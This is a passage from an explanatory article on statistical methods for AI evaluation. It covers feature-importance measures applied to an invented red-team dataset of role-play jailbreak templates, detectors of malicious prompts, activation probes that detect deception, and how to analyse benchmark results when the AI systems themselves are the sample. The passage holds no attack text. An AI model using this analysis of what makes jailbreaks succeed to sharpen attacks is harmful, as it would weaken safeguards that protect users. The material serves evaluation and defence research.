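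An input can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose skilled attackers write long prompts, but their attacks succeed because of the wording. Length then has predictive value, although padding a weak prompt would not make it succeed. A predictor that was also given each prompt's author might not use length at all. Predictive value is enough for a filter, but a developer who wants to make the AI system more robust needs to know what makes attacks succeed.

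### Four importance measures

The simplest useful predictor for the invented dataset forecasts a 25% chance of success for role-play attacks and 15% for other attacks. It has only one input, which makes it easy to see what the common importance measures calculate.

A standardised coefficient is a regression coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of its input. Role-play is 1 in half the rows and 0 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Its coefficient is 0.10, which gives a standardised coefficient of 0.05. This measure shows which inputs a linear predictor uses, but many other predictors, such as random forests, have no coefficients.

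Permutation importance works with any predictor. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests:

1. Measure the predictor's error on a set of rows.
2. Shuffle one input's values among the rows and leave everything else in place.
3. Measure the error of the same predictor on the altered rows.
4. Subtract the original error, then average the result over many shuffles.

The result shows how much the fitted predictor relies on the input. Held-out rows are better for this measurement, because results on training rows also include the input's contribution to overfitting.

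Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, requires a second predictor fitted without the input ("covariate" is another word for input). With both predictors tested on the same held-out rows,

LOCO importance = error without the input − error with it

This estimates predictive value, though only the value that the input adds to the other inputs, and only for the chosen fitting method.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the payoff when only the inputs in a set S take part. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

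φⱼ = Σ [v(S with j) − v(S)] / [d × C(d − 1, |S|)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time in random order and averaging the change when j joins.

SHAP, the best-known version, explains the forecast for a single row. Its payoff is the predictor's forecast given only the inputs in S, with the other inputs usually filled in with values drawn from the data. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over many rows gives one score per input. For a linear predictor, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the row's value minus the average value, with the subtraction done first. In the invented dataset, this is +5 points for role-play rows and −5 points for the others.

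Calculated on all 240 training rows, with squared error, the four measures are:

| Measure | Value for role-play | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | 0.05 | use by the predictor |
| Permutation importance | 0.005 | use by the predictor |
| LOCO | 0.0025 | predictive value |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.05 | use by the predictor |

The four measures use different scales, so inputs can be meaningfully compared only within the same measure. None of them estimates a causal effect.

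LOCO importance also depends on which rows the team holds out together. Role-play's importance is 0.001 when the team leaves out one row at a time, but −0.005 when it leaves out one template at a time, because adding role-play then raises the error from 0.167 to 0.172. The gap the predictor learned comes mostly from one very successful template, and it makes forecasts for new templates slightly worse.

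### What 20 test rows can show

With 20 held-out rows, each changed prediction moves accuracy by 5 points. Suppose dropping an input turns four correct predictions wrong and one wrong prediction correct. The input's importance, measured as the drop in accuracy, is 15 points, but a sign test on the five changes gives a p-value of 0.38. The smallest drop that could give a p-value below 0.05 is 30 points, which requires six predictions to change, all from correct to wrong.

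Averaging over more shuffles makes permutation importance look more precise, but it adds no data to the 20 rows. Using squared error instead of accuracy helps, because squared error reflects changes in a forecast even when the forecast stays on the same side of 50%. In the invented dataset, role-play has an importance of exactly zero when measured by accuracy, because forecasts of 25% and 15% both count as predictions of failure.

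### Inputs that go together

Suppose nearly all role-play prompts are long and nearly all other prompts are short. Shuffling the lengths then creates short role-play prompts and long plain ones, which the predictor never saw in training. Permutation importance therefore measures how much the predictor's extrapolations to these prompts differ from its original forecasts. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical predictor that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men.

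Hooker and Mentch tested the effect in simulations with ten inputs whose true importance they knew. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. With 2,000 rows and independent inputs, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked the inputs correctly. They then gave two of the inputs with a weight of 1 a correlation of 0.9. The forests and neural networks ranked this pair above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked the inputs correctly.

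In another version, the correlated pair had weights of 0.8, so both inputs should have ranked below the three with a weight of 1. In small samples, even a weak correlation pushed the pair above the other three. More data fixed the problem when the correlation was weak, but at high correlations the pair still ranked too high even with 5,000 rows.

A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended on only one of two closely correlated inputs. Random forests fitted to 200 rows were accurate where there were data. In the empty regions, where one input was high and the other low, each tree took its forecast from the nearest rows, some of which matched on the irrelevant input. Shuffling the irrelevant input moved many rows into these regions and changed their forecasts, so that input appeared to matter. Neural networks failed differently, with forecasts that varied widely from one fit to the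 next.

Hooker and Mentch recommend two kinds of replacement. Conditional permutation draws new values of the input from its distribution given the other inputs, so a role-play prompt would get the length of another role-play prompt. But the team has to estimate that distribution, which is difficult with few rows. The other option is to refit the predictor, either without the input (LOCO) or with a shuffled copy in its place. The shuffled copy keeps the number of inputs the same, which makes the two predictors easier to compare. In simulations with 200 rows, these methods ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou also argue against shuffling without refitting in the paper's 2019 revision, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

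Refitting avoids extrapolation but makes correlated inputs look unimportant, because the refitted model can use one in place of the other. Hooker and Mentch derive formulas for the size of this effect in linear regression. The table shows the importance of two standardised inputs, A and B, which have a correlation of 0.9. Importance is in units of β², where β is the coefficient of an input that affects the outcome. The last row uses the Shapley formula with a different payoff, the reduction in squared error after refitting.

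| Measure | A and B both matter: each input | Only A matters: A | Only A matters: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley, on prediction error | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If both inputs matter, dropping either one raises the squared error by only 0.19β², but dropping both raises it by 3.8β², 20 times as much. A team that looked at LOCO scores one input at a time could discard both. Shapley values divide the 3.8β² equally between the inputs, but when only A matters they still assign B 40% of the credit, which would be wrong as a guide to what causes success.

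Small samples make the problem with LOCO worse. Each coefficient a regression estimates adds error, about 1/60 (0.017) with 60 rows and a noise standard deviation of 1. If A and B both have a coefficient of 0.2, each has a LOCO importance in the population of 0.19 × 0.04, or 0.008, which is less than the error added by estimating its coefficient. Dropping either input would improve the forecasts on average, even though the pair together has an importance of 0.15. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove pairs of inputs and refit the model. A team with few rows could go further by deciding in advance which inputs belong together and reporting one score for each group.

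### Would the ranking come out the same again?

An importance ranking can change for three reasons. Shuffles and SHAP's sampling of input sets are random, so running the same software twice can give different results. The scores are averages over particular rows, and other rows would give other averages. Fitting the predictor to a new dataset would also produce a different predictor.

More computation removes the randomness from shuffling. Explaining more rows makes the average more precise, and these rows can be easy to obtain because SHAP doesn't need their outcomes. The variation from refitting falls only when the team has more independent training data, and it is usually the largest of the three sources of variation in small evaluation datasets.

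Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, tested how many rows SHAP has to explain before its ranking of inputs is stable. They fitted random forests to seven public datasets, such as house prices and the strength of concrete, and used 50 explained rows to find the top five inputs. On average, 92% to 100% of these were also in the top five from a reference set of up to 600 rows. (Two of the datasets have only four or five usable inputs, so their top fives had to match.) This suggests that explaining 50 rows may be enough for a given forest, but each comparison used the same fitted forest, so it doesn't show that a forest fitted to new data would have the same top five. Their bootstrap has the same limit, because it resamples the explained rows and keeps the forest fixed.

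The two kinds of stability differ sharply in the invented dataset. The role-play predictor has a SHAP value of +5 or −5 points in every row, so its average absolute value is 5 points whichever rows the team explains. But the 10-point gap behind those values has a standard error of 11.4 points.

Even with the same predictor, the choice of importance measure can matter more than the choice of rows. In another test, Kim and colleagues used a neural network to compare ordinary SHAP with a version that fills in missing inputs from their conditional distribution. On five datasets, the two versions shared only 52% to 70% of their top five inputs on average.

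### Tests for a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a test of whether the highest-scoring input is the most important. An ordinary test would be biased because the team picks the top input after seeing the scores. Their test corrects for this by calculating how unlikely that input's lead would be by chance among cases in which it came out on top. If the input passes, the team repeats the test on the second-place input, and so on until one fails. With a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranks confirmed this way are correct. A related test checks whether a group, such as the top five, contains the right inputs in any order.

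If all the scores are independent and have the same standard error, the test for the winner is the same as an ordinary two-sided comparison with the runner-up. At the 5% level, the lead must be at least 2.8 times that standard error. Scores of 0.12 and 0.08 with standard errors of 0.02 would not meet this threshold (p = 0.16).

Checking the result after each added shuffle and stopping when the test succeeds raises the chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a sequential version of the test that accounts for these repeated checks. Their methods guarantee the ranking for a given predictor or, for LOCO, a given pair of predictors. The usual standard errors assume independent rows, so a team with clustered data would need to calculate them by template.

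A cluster bootstrap of the ranks covers the variation from refitting as well:

1. Resample whole templates, as in the cluster bootstrap for a success rate.
2. Repeat the whole fitting procedure, including any tuning and selection of inputs.
3. Calculate the importance of every input and rank them.
4. Do this 1,000 times and report the range of ranks for each input.

If the team measures importance on held-out rows, it has to keep all copies of a template in the same fold, or the bootstrap itself will cause leakage. In the invented dataset, drawing six role-play templates and six others each time would put the role-play group behind in about 16% of the resamples, so a ranking that puts role-play first because of its 10-point gap deserves little trust. With so few templates, the bootstrap's ranges are probably too narrow, for the same reason its confidence intervals are.

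### Stability selection

The same idea can be used to choose inputs as well as rank them. In stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, the team repeatedly draws a random half of the data and runs lasso or another selection method on it. It keeps the inputs that the method selects in at least a share π of the halves, such as 90%. If the method selects q of p inputs on average, then

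expected number of false selections ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) × p]

This bound holds for any π above 50%, provided the method does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select any of the irrelevant inputs. With 50 inputs, an average of five selected and π = 0.9, the bound is 25/(0.8 × 50), or about 0.6 false selections. With only ten inputs, it is about 3.1, which guarantees almost nothing.

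The bound can be far too pessimistic, and the method can miss many useful inputs. In the earlier lasso example with five useful and five useless inputs, stability selection with the same cut-off and π = 0.9 would keep a given useless input in only 1.5% of datasets. That is an average of 0.07 false selections per dataset, against a bound of 3.4. But it would keep a given useful input in only 19% of datasets, compared with 65% for lasso alone. So if an input fails this test, the team can't conclude that it has no effect.

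For clustered data, each half should contain whole templates. If rows were split at random, nearly every half would include some rows from the template with 14 successes, so role-play would appear far more stable than it is.

### Which sources does an input depend on?

Instead of drawing random halves, a team can leave out one source at a time and watch how the coefficients change. Fomin used this approach to study the malicious-prompt predictor that did so much worse on new datasets. He defined the retention of input j as

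rⱼ = min over datasets i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

where wⱼ is the input's coefficient when the predictor trains on all the datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient without dataset i. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset matters much to the coefficient. A negative value means that leaving out some dataset reverses its sign.

The inputs were features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, had extracted from the AI system's activations. Fomin examined each model's 50 features with the largest coefficients and classed those with a retention below 0.5 as dependent on a particular dataset. Fourteen features met this criterion on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). One feature fired much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, as a good sign of an attack should, but kept only 3% of its coefficient when one dataset was left out. Checking only how often features fire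 on each class would have missed this feature and five others on Llama-3.1-8B.

The ranking by retention is more useful than the share of features counted as dependent, because the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary. On Llama-3.1-8B, that share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Retention is also a minimum, so it tends to fall as the number of datasets grows, even if each dataset has only a modest influence.

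Fomin also used retention to adjust explanations of single prompts, multiplying each feature's contribution to the score by its retention. This changed the 20 most influential features for 98% of 1,000 prompts. He has not yet tested whether people find the new explanations more accurate.

In the invented dataset, role-play has a retention of 0.1 because leaving out the template with 14 successes reduces the role-play coefficient from 10 points to 1. This makes the evidence for an effect weak, but role-play may still have one. With only 12 templates, the estimate of even a real effect can easily depend on one of them.

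### Shuffling templates instead of rows

A permutation test can check whether role-play is associated with success. All 20 rows of a template share the same role-play label, so the team should shuffle the labels among templates and keep each template's rows together. There are 924 ways to choose which six of the 12 templates carry the label. If role-play made no difference, and the templates were otherwise comparable, each arrangement would be equally likely.

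The observed gap is 10 points. Of the 924 ways of dividing these templates, 456 give a gap at least that large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.49.

Shuffling the labels among rows instead gives a p-value of about 0.08, because it treats the data as 240 independent trials. Most of those shuffles would also label some rows of a template as role-play and others as not, which could never happen in the real data. The same mistake distorts permutation importance, so the team should shuffle role-play among whole templates there too. It can shuffle request length among the rows of the same template, because length varies within each template.

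The number of templates limits how strong the evidence can be. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002, and the team would get it only if the six role-play templates were the six most successful. With four templates of each kind, there are 70 arrangements and the smallest p-value is 0.03. With three of each kind, there are 20, so the p-value can't go below 0.10 however many requests the team sends.

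Even a p-value of 0.002 would show only an association. If the team's best writer had written all the role-play templates, the test couldn't separate the writer's effect from that of the role-play.

### Changing the input on purpose

The team could separate them with an experiment, by writing each of its 12 templates in two versions, with and without role-play, and sending each version ten randomly assigned requests. This still takes 240 rows, but it compares versions of the same template, so a template that is strong for other reasons helps both versions equally. If role-play has the same effect on every template, the standard error of the gap is 4.6 points instead of 11.4. If its effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 5.4.

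In a factorial design, the team varies several inputs at once and tests every combination of their values. If the inputs are role-play (present or absent), language (English or Finnish) and length (short or long), each template has eight versions, which makes 96 across the 12 templates. With two or three requests per version, the team would need about as many rows as before, and it could estimate all three effects with nearly the same precision because every row contributes to all three comparisons. The design also makes the inputs uncorrelated, so the team doesn't have to decide how to divide a shared effect among them.

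A factorial design can also reveal interactions, such as role-play working in English but not in Finnish. Ordinary red-team data may include no role-play in Finnish, so a predictor fitted to it could only extrapolate to that combination. Interactions are harder to measure, though, because the difference between role-play's effects in the two languages has about twice the standard error of its overall effect.

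Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied four factors when they built predictors that detect deception from an AI system's activations. To train such a predictor, they instructed the system to be honest or deceptive and gave it simple factual statements. They then fitted 2,000 predictors with different combinations of instructions, statements, layers of the system and parts of the response. The share of the variance in AUC that each factor explained was:

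| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Part of the response used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Because the researchers set these factors themselves, they can say that changing the instructions changes the predictor's performance. An importance score calculated from other people's published predictors couldn't support that claim, since people who choose better instructions may also choose better layers.

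The percentages depend on the settings Natarajan and colleagues chose. They tried only three layers, and a wider range might have made the choice of layer look more important. They also scored the predictors on the same 150 responses from three datasets. Fitting 2,000 predictors makes the comparison between factors precise for those responses, but it doesn't show that instructions would matter as much for other kinds of deception.

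A factorial design is the better choice when the question is causal and the team can change an input without changing much else. Language is easy to change this way. Role-play is harder because rewriting a template as a scene also changes its length and vocabulary, so the experiment measures the effect of the whole rewrite. The team can't assign values to an input such as the attacker's skill.

The design is also a poor way to measure predictive value. It forces half the attacks to use role-play and breaks the link between role-play and length, but a filter will face attacks in which both inputs occur at their natural frequencies and are correlated. The design is also impractical for 50 candidate inputs, which would have 2⁵⁰ combinations even with two values each. In that case, the team could use importance scores on its existing data to pick three or four inputs, then test those in a factorial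 experiment on newly written templates.

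## What if the AI systems themselves are the sample?

In some studies, each row of data describes one AI system. The outcome is usually a benchmark score, and the inputs are facts about the system, such as its size, release date, developer or training method. Researchers use these tables to ask questions such as whether larger systems score higher on knowledge benchmarks or whether a particular training method makes systems safer. They face the same problem as the red team with its 12 templates, except that they can't create more developers the way a red team can write more templates.

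### Why AI systems resemble each other

A developer often releases several systems built on the same base, which is the network produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. Other companies may build on that base too, as NVIDIA did when it made Nemotron-70B from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Developers also train on much of the same web text and borrow each other's methods. Some train one system on another's output, which is called distillation. Any of these connections can give two systems the same strengths and blind spots.

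One AI system can also appear several times in the results. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, evaluated 53 systems in 82 configurations. Some systems appear more than once because reasoning before answering can be switched on or off. For a claim about AI systems in general, the sample size is at most 53, and it is effectively smaller because some systems share a developer or base model.

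### Identical mistakes

Two systems may give the same right answer because both know it. The same wrong answer is better evidence of a connection, because there are many possible wrong answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used 400 obscure questions, such as the year in which a little-known university was founded. For each pair of systems, Li counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong, excluding refusals.

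| Pair | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | 23% |
| GLM 4.6 and 4.7 | 21% |
| GLM 4.5 and 4.6 | 4% |
| Systems from different developers (median) | 0% |

By this measure, GLM 4.5 and 4.6 look almost as unrelated as systems from different companies, so a shared name doesn't reliably show that two systems are closely related.

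Some systems from different companies do make the same mistakes. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as each of four other companies' systems 36% to 50% of the time, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other systems' outputs. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to 8 of the 21 questions they both got wrong. But the Wilson interval for 8 out of 21 is 21% to 59%, and Li found these pairs by searching about 14,000 pairs, so some of the highest figures are probably due to chance.

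A low figure doesn't show that two systems are independent either. Nemotron-70B and Llama 3.1 70B get almost the same obscure facts right, as expected from their shared base, yet they gave the same wrong answer only 8% of the time. Li's explanation is that NVIDIA's further training changed how Nemotron words its wrong answers.

### Leaving out one system at a time

Li's main aim was to estimate the size of AI systems whose developers keep it secret. Size here means the number of parameters, the values that a system learns in training. Larger systems can store more facts, so Li tested 93 open-weight systems of known size, from 19 developers, on 1,311 questions and fitted a line:

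accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

Solving this for size lets us estimate a system's parameter count from its score. A system that answers 70% of the questions correctly should have about 760 billion parameters.

Li checked the line with leave-one-out cross-validation. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the estimates within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. (Li's account of the worst errors should be read with care. The text puts the estimate for Nemotron-70B at seven times its true size, but the table of results puts it at 1.2 times.)

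The 93 rows are related. Li's results table contains ten GLM systems of known size from the developer Z.ai, and the line overestimates all ten by a factor of 1.3 to 3.0. The table also has seven pairs of rows that each show one open system with and without extended reasoning. Most of these pairs are probably among the 93, so when Li leaves out one row of a pair, the other often stays in the training data.

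Li's cross-validation leaves out single systems, whereas leave-one-family-out validation would hold out all of a developer's systems together. The stricter test would probably give a similar median error for this predictor, because a line with two coefficients cannot distinguish between developers. By a rough calculation, removing all ten GLM systems from the training data would raise their average overestimate only from about 1.8 times to about 2 times.

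The choice of test would matter much more for a predictor that used the developer as an input. It could learn to divide its estimates for GLM systems by 1.8, much as the lookup predictor recognised templates. That would lower its leave-one-out error but wouldn't improve its estimates for a new developer's systems.

Even with the simple line, the rows provide less evidence because they are related. For the seven developers with at least six open systems in Li's table, the errors (on a logarithmic scale) have an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.1. At that value, the 93 rows give about as precise an estimate of the line's average error as 50 independent systems would.

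### Forecasts for developers outside the sample

Li wants estimates for closed systems, but some of their developers, including Anthropic and xAI, have no open systems in the table. Such a developer may differ from the 19 in ways that affect its score. Li's method puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion. The later Opus systems refuse to answer more often, and a refusal scores zero even if the system could have answered correctly, so Li doesn't take the lower estimate as a sign that the system shrank.

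The scoring rule matters for the same reason. Li's default doesn't penalize wrong answers. Adding a two-point penalty for each wrong answer raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1, which usually guesses, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. Yet the median leave-one-out error on the open systems rises only from 1.48 to 1.68, so cross-validation on open systems is a weak guide to which rule suits the closed ones.

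*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), an independent check of the paper's first version, found even larger swings. Removing ambiguous questions and a rule that stopped scores on hard questions from going below zero reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from almost 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC see the drop as a sign that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and they don't offer 1.5 trillion as a better estimate. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval comes from the spread of the open systems around the line, so it is too narrow if closed systems differ from open ones in some further way.

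### Holding out a whole family

*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) held out whole model families when predicting how an AI system's scores would change after further training on mathematics, code, science or reading. Current scores alone aren't enough for this prediction, because if two systems have the same scores but would respond differently to training, any predictor that uses only those scores must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the difference between their responses.

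They therefore made four short, standard training runs from each checkpoint (a saved copy of a system) and recorded how each run changed five scores. This added 20 inputs to the five current scores. They developed their predictors on three families, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, by fitting to two and testing on the third. Then they tested the predictors on GLM-4-9B and later on Granite-3.1-8B, each time fixing the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

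| Test family | Reduction in squared error, compared with current scores alone |
|---|---|
| Three development families, each held out in turn | 39% |
| GLM-4-9B | 72% or 78%, depending on the predictor |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 78% |

(The last figure follows from the typical errors they report, 0.544 and 1.172.)

The percentages look impressive partly because predictions from current scores alone were so poor. On GLM, those predictions had a balanced accuracy of 0.366 on whether a score would rise or fall, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The better predictor reached 0.754.

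Testing on GLM also revealed a failure that hadn't appeared in the development families. For training on science, one of the predictors got the direction of the change wrong for all 27 GLM checkpoints and in four further repeats. These repeats make it very likely that GLM really does respond differently, but they all come from one family. Liu and colleagues responded by choosing between their two predictors separately for each type of training, and they fixed this rule before testing Granite. On Granite, the rule did slightly worse than using one of the predictors throughout. Two new families are too few to show whether the rule helps in general.

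A stricter design holds out families and questions together. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* to predict when rewriting a prompt would turn an AI system's right answer into a wrong one. They took 500 multiple-choice questions, each rewritten in six ways. For every test, they removed one family of rewrites from the training data, along with all versions of the test questions. The AUC was 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B. However, they used the same set of questions to choose which layers of each system to measure, so that choice was not held out. The study also covered only two systems, so it can't show how the predictor would do on a third.

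The same design for AI systems would fit a predictor to answers from some developers' systems to some questions, then test it on answers from a new developer's systems to new questions. Li sorted the questions into levels of difficulty according to which of six landmark systems could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong. Four of those landmarks are Qwen systems from Alibaba. To hold out Alibaba completely, Li would have to remove its rows and also sort and select the questions again without those four systems.

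### Separating size, date and developer

Newer AI systems tend to be larger, so a predictor can easily credit one input with the effect of the other. In Li's data on 100 open systems released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy rose by 0.95 percentage points a month when release date was the only input. With size in the regression as well, the rise was only 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). The two figures are connected by a standard formula:

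effect of date alone = effect of date at fixed size + effect of size × growth in size

Here the effect of size is 14.45 points per tenfold increase, and growth is the monthly increase in log₁₀(size). By these figures, the systems in the sample grew about 4.8-fold a year, and that growth accounts for most of the apparent effect of date.

The answer also depends on how the analyst measures size. Many recent systems are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each word. When Li counted only the parameters in use, the effect of date went back up to 0.84 points a month. Li prefers the total count because a system can store facts in all of its parameters, and the total predicts accuracy better among the 41 mixtures of experts. But someone who preferred the other measure could conclude from the same systems that newer ones store facts far more efficiently.

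In the extreme case, more rows of the same kind would not help separate the effects of size and date. Suppose every developer releases one system a year, each ten times as large as its last, and scores rise by ten points a year. A predictor based only on size would fit as well as one based only on date. The two would give different predictions for a small system released next year, but the sample contains no recent small systems to test them on.

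Differences between developers are a third possible explanation for the scores, along with size and date. An analyst can allow for them by giving each developer its own baseline in the regression. If each developer has only one system, though, the baselines fit every score exactly, so the effects of size and date can't be estimated. With several systems per developer, the regression can estimate effects from differences between systems from the same developer, but in the example above it still couldn't separate size from date.

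Data are scarcest for the largest systems, which are often the ones people most want to know about. Li warns that estimates above about a trillion parameters rest on only two reference points. One is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the line gives estimates of 2.2 trillion with extended reasoning and 181 billion without. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is about three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it depends on the line staying straight well beyond the data.

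### Six developers

Suppose three of six developers use a certain training method, and all three have safer systems than the three that don't. There are only 20 ways to choose which three developers use the method, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from a permutation test is 0.10. Testing 30 systems from each developer on 10,000 prompts each wouldn't lower that minimum, because there would still be only six developers.

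A t-test on the six developers' averages could give a smaller p-value, but only by assuming that those averages follow a normal distribution, and six values are too few to confirm that. Rare methods are hard to study even with many developers. If just one of Li's 19 developers used a method, and that developer's systems scored highest, the one-sided p-value would be 1/19, or 0.053. Developers also choose their methods, and those that adopt an expensive one may have more money, more staff and better data, so a low p-value wouldn't show that the method was responsible.

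*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests the cultural values that AI systems express. The researchers warn that with panels of 11 to 20 systems, significance tests with a nominal 5% error rate have actual error rates of 8% to 12%. They cite the econometricians Cameron and Miller, who say that clustered standard errors are too small with few clusters and give a threshold of about 50 clusters, but they don't show how they arrived at the 8% to 12% range.

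Suppose an analyst compares the average scores of two groups of unrelated AI systems, using an uncorrected clustered standard error and the usual multiplier of 1.96. If the scores are normally distributed and the groups have the same true average, the test will wrongly find a difference about 11% of the time with five systems in one group and six in the other, and about 8% of the time with ten in each. The small-sample corrections described earlier bring the error rate for two groups of ten back to 5%.

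But those corrections treat the systems as independent clusters. If six developers each contribute three systems, and scores from the same developer have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, an ordinary t-test of a method that three of the developers use would give a false positive nearly 20% of the time. The clusters here are the six developers, so the analyst again has only 20 possible arrangements.

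### Comparisons that need fewer developers

Some questions can be answered by comparing systems within a family, which removes the effect of whatever the family has in common. Sturb and LawrenceC checked Li's finding about release dates this way. Earlier researchers had estimated that the size a system needs for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. If that were true of Li's questions, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by more than a point a month. Sturb and LawrenceC gave each of 33 families its own baseline, and in a separate regression gave each developer its own. In every version, the effect of release date was within 0.4 points a month of zero.

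This is good evidence that knowledge of obscure facts doesn't follow the trend for reasoning. Li's interval probably understates the uncertainty, because its bootstrap resamples individual systems instead of developers. But even if the true standard error were three times as large, the predicted rise would still be almost four standard errors away from the estimate.

Switching a feature on and off in the same system gives an even closer comparison. Li compared 30 pairs of results with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average change across all 30 was +2.3 points, with a range of −11.0 to +17.3. A sign test on 18 out of 30 gives a p-value of 0.36, even if we treat pairs from the same developer as independent. Burkert and colleagues found a more consistent benefit for translation, but reasoning helped less with detecting grammatical errors and made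 some systems worse at it.

Comparing systems within a family can show the effects only of factors that vary within that family. If a developer uses a training method for all of its systems, no comparison among them can show what the method does. Researchers can instead test the method with controlled training runs. They train some copies of the same base model with the method and others without it, and keep everything else the same, including size, date and developer. Repeating the runs with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between the two groups comes from chance in training.

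The result is still evidence only about that base model. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 27 checkpoints from one family all departed from a pattern learned from three other families. To claim that a method works on AI systems in general, a researcher would have to repeat the experiment on base models from several developers and count each base model as roughly one observation. Full training runs are expensive, and small base models may respond differently from the large ones that matter most.

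Researchers can also limit their claims to the systems they tested. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 AI systems scenarios with two defensible choices and tested whether the systems' rank order stayed the same when the topic or the role changed. They treated the scenario as the unit of analysis, which is right for a claim about only those 20 systems. They write that ranking AI systems requires treating them as clusters, but this is necessary only if the conclusion extends to other systems. Developers replace systems often, so a ranking of named systems soon goes out of date.
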